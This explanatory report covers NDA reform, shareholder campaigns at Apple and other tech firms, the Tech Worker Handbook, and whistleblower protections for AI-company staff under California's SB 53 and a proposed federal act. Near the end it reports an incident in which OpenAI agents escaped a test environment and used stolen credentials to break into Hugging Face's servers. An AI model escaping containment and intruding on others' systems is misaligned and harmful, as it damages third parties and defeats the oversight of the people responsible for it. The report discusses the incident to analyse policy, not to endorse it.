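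So Apple did have some of the clauses it had told the SEC it was not aware of. This doesn't prove that Apple lied, because a company with around 150,000 employees may not know what is in every contract. But Scarlett's agreement had been public for a year by then. The review also didn't include the number of restrictive clauses, a list of countries or any examples, so outsiders can't check whether "limited" is a fair description.

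Kristin Hull, Nia's chief executive, called the outcome "huge" and said Apple had agreed to remove concealment clauses, 9to5Mac reported. Apple's own promise was narrower. The company still uses non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements, with an exception for unlawful conduct, and it didn't promise to tell people who had signed restrictive terms that it would no longer enforce them. Judge Alsup saw the same weakness in Pinterest's promise.

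Apple did make its policy much easier for an ordinary employee to understand. The version the board quoted to shareholders protected talk about "working conditions" without saying what that covered. The version in the report names harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct you have reason to believe is unlawful", and applies this protection to every Apple policy.

After the 2022 vote, Nia asked to meet a board member, but none agreed. Investors then proposed requiring a director to meet the people behind any proposal that won a majority of non-insider votes. Apple again failed to persuade the SEC to let it omit the proposal, but only 6.45% of votes supported it, according to *Board policy at APPLE INC*, an entry in the vote database of PRI, an investor network. One investor that opposed it, Anima Sgr, thought Apple had responded adequately to the original proposal.

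### Changes at other companies

Six of the coalition's proposals reached a vote in the 2021–2022 season, and three won majorities, at Apple, IBM (65%) and Twitter (69%). At Meta, independent shareholders cast 62% of their votes in favour, but insiders held enough votes to defeat the proposal. Floberg reports no change to contracts at IBM or Twitter. Some of the clearest gains came from companies that agreed to change without a vote.

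The strongest commitments put the protection into the contract. Twilio and Expensify agreed to add California's wording to all their employment agreements, as did Pinterest, according to Nia Impact Capital. Salesforce agreed to extend the protections of California's Act to all its US employees, and in return the investors withdrew their proposal. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop including NDAs in separation agreements. A company can't change a signed contract on its own, though it can still change the wording it offers to future employees.

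Alphabet's commitment was closer to a statement of policy. Its subsidiary Google refused to talk to the coalition, then said in a proxy statement that it would narrow its NDAs in cases of assault, harassment and discrimination. Apple's wording in US separation agreements binds the company once someone signs, while its promise not to enforce older terms elsewhere is a policy. A worker could try to enforce a public promise like that in court, but this would be harder than enforcing a contract term.

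Floberg concludes that "hundreds of thousands of employees" can now share their stories. Given the size of these companies, the announcements plausibly cover that many people, but nobody has measured how many have spoken more freely as a result.

The new California law also made these companies easier to persuade. They already had to rewrite their contracts for staff there, and Ozoma asked them, as Hinchliffe quotes her, "what is the reason for not expanding those protections for your entire workforce?" Using the same wording in everyone else's contracts cost very little. Investor pressure might have achieved much less if the coalition had asked for something expensive or something no state required.

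### When investor pressure fails

By January 2026, Ozoma was more pessimistic about investors. De Angelis asked whether her approach could work against tech companies' ties to the arms industry, where there may be no financial leverage. She answered that campaigners in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom would make little progress while their governments supported the conduct in question. She said that "if you don't even have leverage with your own government", you won't have it with shareholders or with people inside the companies who profit from the work.

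Ozoma suggested applying pressure wherever a government is more sympathetic, and gave the example of Ireland, where many of these companies have their international headquarters. She was talking about military contracts rather than NDAs, but the Apple campaign fits her suggestion well, because a state law and an SEC decision both helped Nia.

The SEC has since made shareholder proposals much easier to block. Companies can now leave them out without a review by SEC staff, according to coverage of Apple's 2026 meeting by Minerva Analytics, a research firm that follows shareholder votes. The SEC had already replaced its earlier guidance on proposals, Staff Legal Bulletin 14L, with Bulletin 14M, which Minerva considers part of a turn against shareholders. Minerva also found that investors withdrew several proposals from the Apple meeting after the company asked to exclude them, even though the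 SEC had not agreed that it could.

These changes would probably have mattered in 2021. Apple had to hold the vote on concealment clauses because the SEC's staff rejected its argument that it had already done what Nia wanted. Under the new practice, Apple could have relied on its own judgment and left the proposal off the ballot, and Nia might have had to sue to get it back on.

### The Tech Worker Handbook

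Ozoma launched the Tech Worker Handbook on October 6, 2021, the day before California's governor signed the Silenced No More Act. Axios' *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers* reported that Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, paid for it. Ozoma coordinated the project and wrote the introduction, but specialists wrote most of the advice. The Signals Network, a charity that supports whistleblowers, produced the legal guide. Lioness, which helps workers tell their stories publicly, wrote the media guide. The security expert Matt Mitchell and Elite Strategy Global covered security, and the Whistleblowing International Network collected whistleblowers' own stories.

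The charity spent months interviewing lawyers and whistleblowers for the legal guide, according to The Signals Network's *Launch of The Tech Worker Handbook*. The interviewees included Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and Peter Rukin, who had represented Ozoma against Pinterest.

Ozoma writes that *The Tech Worker Handbook* is for everyone who works in tech, including warehouse staff, content moderators and cleaners. She says it is not a "call to action to whistleblow", because speaking out is an individual decision that people should make only after considering the risks, their options and what they hope to achieve. She does want more openness, and writes that there is "no chance of accountability without transparency". But the person who speaks out faces most of the consequences, and she knows from Pinterest how serious they can be.

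### One worker's decision

Suppose an engineer on a work visa discovers that her company is keeping recordings it promised customers it would delete. The Signals Network's *The Tech Worker Handbook Legal* would have her start with a personal assessment, a list of 51 questions about her goals, evidence, money and tolerance for risk. One of the first is whether her job lets her see enough to be sure the company is breaking its promise. Another team might delete the recordings later, and a colleague who knows that system could tell her.

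She then has to work out what kind of wrongdoing this is. Breaking a privacy law, breaking a company policy and misleading shareholders call for different agencies and different lawyers. An employment lawyer might be right for a pay dispute like Ozoma's but a poor choice for a case about customer data. The guide suggests that she prepare a short summary and a timeline before she contacts a lawyer.

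The security guide covers workers who have only company devices and those whose own phones run company-managed software. If a worker searches for a whistleblower lawyer on her work laptop, her employer may find out before she has contacted one.

The legal guide warns that the process can take years. It includes questions about a worker's savings, health care and child care, what would happen to her immigration status if the company fired her, and whether she could accept never working in the industry again. She might decide to find another job first, though leaving would cut her off from new evidence.

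She also has to choose between staying anonymous and going public. If only six people can open the files, the company may quickly identify her. Unique marks on her copies or traces left by a printer could also give her away. Going public would let her explain the documents herself, but expose her to personal attacks and perhaps scare off colleagues who would otherwise support her. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, advises her to pick one, because "the worst approach you can take is to remain semi-anonymous".

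If a worker wants to talk to a reporter, the media guide explains when a friendly conversation makes her a source and what speaking "on background" means. She needs to settle these terms before she says anything important. The stories guide contains earlier whistleblowers' own accounts of how they fared.

The engineer could do all of this and still decide to stay quiet. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union says in the legal guide that staying quiet is okay for people whose personal situation prevents them from speaking. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the 2018 Google walkout, asks readers to consider who will get hurt if the information stays hidden. The guide leaves the engineer to weigh their advice herself, which is consistent with Ozoma's refusal to tell people to blow the whistle.

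### The limits of advice

It is hard to tell how much the Handbook has helped. Its home page gives no reader or download figures and no revision date. Ozoma called it a "living document", but at least one page looks old. The *Acknowledgments* page says that the Silenced No More Act "will allow" Californians to talk about discrimination, although the Act has been in force since January 2022. A reader who relied on outdated advice about NDAs could misjudge what she is free to say.

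The larger problem is money. The legal guide has a budget template, but a worker with no savings will mainly learn from it that she can't afford to lose her job. Some lawyers work on contingency, taking a share of any award instead of charging by the hour, so they have little reason to accept a case that is unlikely to produce a large award, however serious the wrongdoing. The guide also describes government programmes that pay whistleblowers, but these cover matters such as securities fraud, tax and false claims for public money. They would not normally pay someone for reporting racial discrimination, as Ozoma did.

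The Signals Network acknowledges much of this in its guide, which says that it isn't legal advice and can't eliminate the risk. In it, Devine warns that someone who gives up halfway would have done better to keep quiet. The charity also helps whistleblowers directly, but in September 2021 it was supporting only about three dozen people across 12 countries.

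## What this means for employees of AI companies

### Ozoma's views on AI

While Ozoma was still working on the Handbook, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, called her for advice. Gebru felt that Google was harassing her, and Ozoma told her to take notes. The next day, Gebru lost her job. She says Google fired her over a paper about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while Google says she resigned. Gebru told the story in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023), a conversation with Ozoma and Safiya Noble, a UCLA professor who wrote a book on racism in search engines.

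Ozoma was mostly worried about algorithms that people can't avoid. Using ChatGPT is a choice, she said, but a Black patient with kidney disease doesn't choose the algorithm that helps determine her care, and a home buyer doesn't choose the one her mortgage company uses. She also mentioned people whom the police had arrested after a face-recognition system matched them wrongly. Her main complaint about chatbots was that they strip away context and present one answer as the only one, without showing sources. (Many chatbots now link to web pages, so this complaint has partly dated.)

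The interviewer, Emily Chang, asked about an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, that called for a pause in AI development. Gebru replied that the three women were discussing harms that were already happening, not "sci fi scenarios". Ozoma's examples were of such current harms. Some AI whistleblowers fear that the technology could cause human extinction, but nothing Ozoma said in the conversation suggests that she campaigns for this reason.

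Ozoma's most relevant argument for AI staff is that workers could talk about "harms that you're seeing in the technology that's being created" if their health insurance didn't depend on their employer. She said she would never even have hired a lawyer at Pinterest if her insurance had also covered children or other relatives. Her argument covers all harms, including lawful ones, so it goes further than the Silenced No More Act. But it probably matters less to senior AI researchers, who may have millions of dollars in company equity to lose.

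In her 2026 interview, Ozoma and De Angelis discussed the people who label data for AI systems, some of whom earn cents an hour in countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh. Ozoma argued that office staff in the United States have the most money and the best access to lawyers. If companies can silence even them "on issues that are already settled in law", she said, nobody will be able to speak up about programming drones that kill people.

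She thinks companies deliberately keep engineers and labellers apart. Someone may work for OpenAI while the labellers work for ten contracting agencies, so that the company can say it never hired them. Ozoma called traditional union organising "next to impossible" under this arrangement and hoped that journalists would tell the labellers' stories instead. Gebru had told Bloomberg about one of these workers, who labelled disturbing text and images that AI models had produced. He found this more traumatic than real material because he went home wondering whether people actually did such things. OpenAI's chief technology officer told Chang that the company had chosen its Kenyan contractor for its known safety standards and had since stopped using it.

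Companies have other reasons to use contractors, mainly cost, so it is hard to show that they do it to keep people apart. But the arrangement weakens Ozoma's own argument, because an engineer who is free to speak can help a labeller only if she knows how the labeller is treated, and according to Ozoma, the companies deliberately keep her from knowing.

Ozoma does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's exit agreements. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) mentioned the Silenced No More Act alongside calls to protect AI whistleblowers, but the outlet made that connection, not Ozoma.

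### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, dates the practice to at least 2017. OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign, or to stop them from selling it.

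*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused anyway and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the story came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision "should never have been something we had in any documents". On May 23, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was also releasing most of them from their promise not to criticise it.

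Pinterest offered Ozoma severance pay, which it didn't otherwise owe her, in return for signing. OpenAI was harsher in one important way, because it threatened to take away something its employees had already earned. California's business groups had defended secrecy as part of what employers buy with severance, but that defence doesn't work when the employer offers only what employees already own.

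The Silenced No More Act was already in force, but it would have voided only part of the OpenAI promise. The Act let a former employee describe unlawful conduct, but it gave her no right to say that OpenAI was releasing products recklessly if the releases were legal. Publicity made OpenAI back down, as it had Pinterest.

### How much AI workers should be free to say

The Silenced No More laws rest on the view that no contract should hide unlawful acts. This position is the easiest to defend because an employer has no legitimate interest in concealing crimes or harassment. Workers and courts can also look up what the law prohibits.

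In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for more in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers complained that sweeping confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws were of little use when the dangers they had in mind were still legal. AI may develop faster than legislators can write rules for it, so a right to warn that depends on existing rules could leave out the most serious dangers. Neel Nanda signed the letter and still runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to the whistleblower support group AIWI.

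AI companies also have good reasons to keep secrets. A rival could use a leaked training method, and a criminal could use a leaked description of how to get past a model's safeguards. A model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, are especially sensitive because anyone who has them can run the model without the company's controls. A broad right to warn about danger would also leave each employee, who may know only some of the facts, to judge what is dangerous.

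### Three people leaving one company

These positions lead to different results. Suppose a recruiter, an engineer and a biologist leave the same large AI company in California, and each signs a separation agreement with an NDA and a non-disparagement clause. The examples are invented, and the conclusions are based on an interpretation of California law, not on anything Ozoma has said.

The recruiter's manager harassed her. Her agreement must include the Silenced No More Act's warning about unlawful acts, which names harassment, so she can tell a friend, a reporter or the next person who applies to work for that manager. The main exception is that the company might still be able to silence her if she complained only to human resources and then settled. Otherwise, her case is simple, because it would be hard to argue that her manager's behaviour is a trade secret.

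The company publicly promised to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the engineer suspects it broke the law by skipping the test for the latest one. A few years ago, this might have been only a broken promise. But California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that failing to follow the plan, or making materially false statements about it, breaks state law.

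So SB 53 also widens what the Silenced No More Act protects. The warning in the engineer's contract covers conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful, and skipping the test now probably counts. The company could argue that skipping the test wasn't an unlawful act "in the workplace", but the legislative staff's example of spoiled meat at a restaurant suggests that the phrase includes dangers to customers. She would still have to be careful with documents. She could say that the company skipped the test, but a file that also revealed how the company trains its models would contain trade secrets unrelated to the violation.

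She would have had less freedom while she still worked there. California's general whistleblower law, which also applies to violations of SB 53, bars employers from punishing any employee for reporting a suspected violation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. That list doesn't include journalists, so her exit agreement may leave her free to tell a newspaper something she could have been fired for disclosing a month earlier.

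The biologist has the hardest case. She ran the company's tests, and the results convinced her that the new model could give an amateur expert-level help in making a pathogen. The company followed its plan, described the results honestly and released the model anyway. If the release was legal, the warning in her contract doesn't help her, and the non-disparagement clause forbids her to say publicly that her former employer acted recklessly.

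### What SB 53 offers the biologist

SB 53 lets some employees report a danger even when nobody has broken the law. The biologist would have to be a "covered employee", meaning her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths from a loss of control over a model and harm from a catastrophic risk. She very likely qualifies because she ran safety tests, but a software engineer who happened to see the same results might not. LawAI expects that courts will have to decide whom the term covers.

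She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

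Her fear about a pathogen fits this definition well. But if she had found that the model gave thousands of people bad medical advice, SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her, because any deaths would come from many separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't one of the listed dangers. LawAI points out that in New York, a danger of significant harm to even one person can be enough.

If the biologist qualifies, she can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. SB 53 also bars contracts that would prevent such a report. She is better off reporting before she leaves, because the law is written for employees and its protection for former employees is less clear. The law doesn't explicitly protect her if she goes to the public, even in an emergency. "Federal authority" may not include members of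 Congress.

The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly updates to the board. This is an improvement on complaining to a manager, but if only a few people ran the tests, the company may be able to guess who made the report. LawAI notes that no rule explicitly forbids the company from finding out.

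It isn't clear what the attorney general would do with the biologist's report. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the state agency that receives companies' incident reports lacks clear powers to make those companies change. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, were somewhat more hopeful because the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. An expert could understand the report but would still need legal authority to act on it.

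The penalties for retaliation are also weak. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for it, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. LawAI thinks the possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies more, since a worker could seek damages and a court order. But Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and that its unclear remedies will lead to more litigation. Either way, a worker deciding whether to report can't be sure what she would get if the company fired her.

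The law also leaves out many people who do safety work. AI companies often hire outside contractors to test their models, and SB 53 doesn't protect them unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a task force convened by Newsom had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Ozoma's point about layers of contractors applies to well-paid specialists as well as data labellers. And SB 53 covers only companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted two that were publicly known to have done so, OpenAI and xAI, though there are probably more by now.

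A recent incident shows how high SB 53's threshold for harm is. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told the government. SB 53 covers the danger of an unsupervised cyberattack, but the employee would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt. Few people could have predicted that from a flaw in a test environment.

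SB 53 is therefore a compromise that favours confidentiality. The biologist can warn the authorities about a danger that breaks no law, but she can't safely give the public warning the 2024 letter called for. The best argument for this arrangement is that officials can read her evidence without publishing the method for making the pathogen, but that argument would be much stronger if they clearly had the power to stop the release.

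Companies could remove much of the conflict by keeping the NDA in her contract but dropping the non-disparagement clause. The NDA could still forbid her to publish the test questions or the model's answers, but she could say that she thought the release was dangerous and that she had told her managers so. This wouldn't solve every case, because some warnings would be hard to believe without the technical details, but she could at least explain why she left.

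Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the City Council on October 5, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. A general warning like his need not reveal secrets, so an ordinary NDA wouldn't necessarily prevent it, though a promise never to criticise the company, like the one OpenAI used to ask for, could.

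### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Ozoma told Bloomberg in 2023 that she hoped Congress would give workers everywhere protections like those in the Silenced No More laws. Congress has since considered a different kind of bill, which would protect people who report AI dangers.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths. This standard already protects US government employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it.

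The bill would cover former employees, and the biologist couldn't sign away her rights in an employment agreement, according to the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill. If the company retaliated, she could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court, where she could win reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. But the bill mainly protects reports made inside a company or to the government, so it wouldn't give her a general right to warn the public either.

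Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the act could fail to protect evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap could affect the engineer, whose complaint is about a breach of California's SB 53.

The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Their amendment would also protect contractors. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National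 Defense Authorization* (2026). It is unclear whether the final law will include the amendment.

Congress doesn't have much time left to pass the bill. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Support from both parties improves its chances, but for now AI workers depend mainly on state law.

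### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

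The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. They also fear that the company's statements about the firings will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

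Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared or which rules they broke. The two accounts may both be partly true, since a researcher can break a real confidentiality policy while giving an outside evaluator something it needs to know. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, but without those details its statement does little to reassure other employees, who need to know what they are allowed to tell METR.

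Better exit agreements would probably not have prevented this dispute. OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' vested equity in 2024, and the three researchers have been able to criticise the company publicly since it fired them. They object to losing their jobs over what they shared while they worked there. The Silenced No More Act wouldn't help unless the information concerned unlawful acts, and nobody has publicly shown that it did.

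SB 53 might not help them either. It was written for employees like them, but it doesn't protect reports to METR, which is a private organisation. They would have a better claim if they had also raised a catastrophic risk or a suspected violation with their managers and could show that OpenAI fired them for that.

Retaliation can be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that it did not fire her over her objections. She denies discriminating. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that everyone still at the company can see this.
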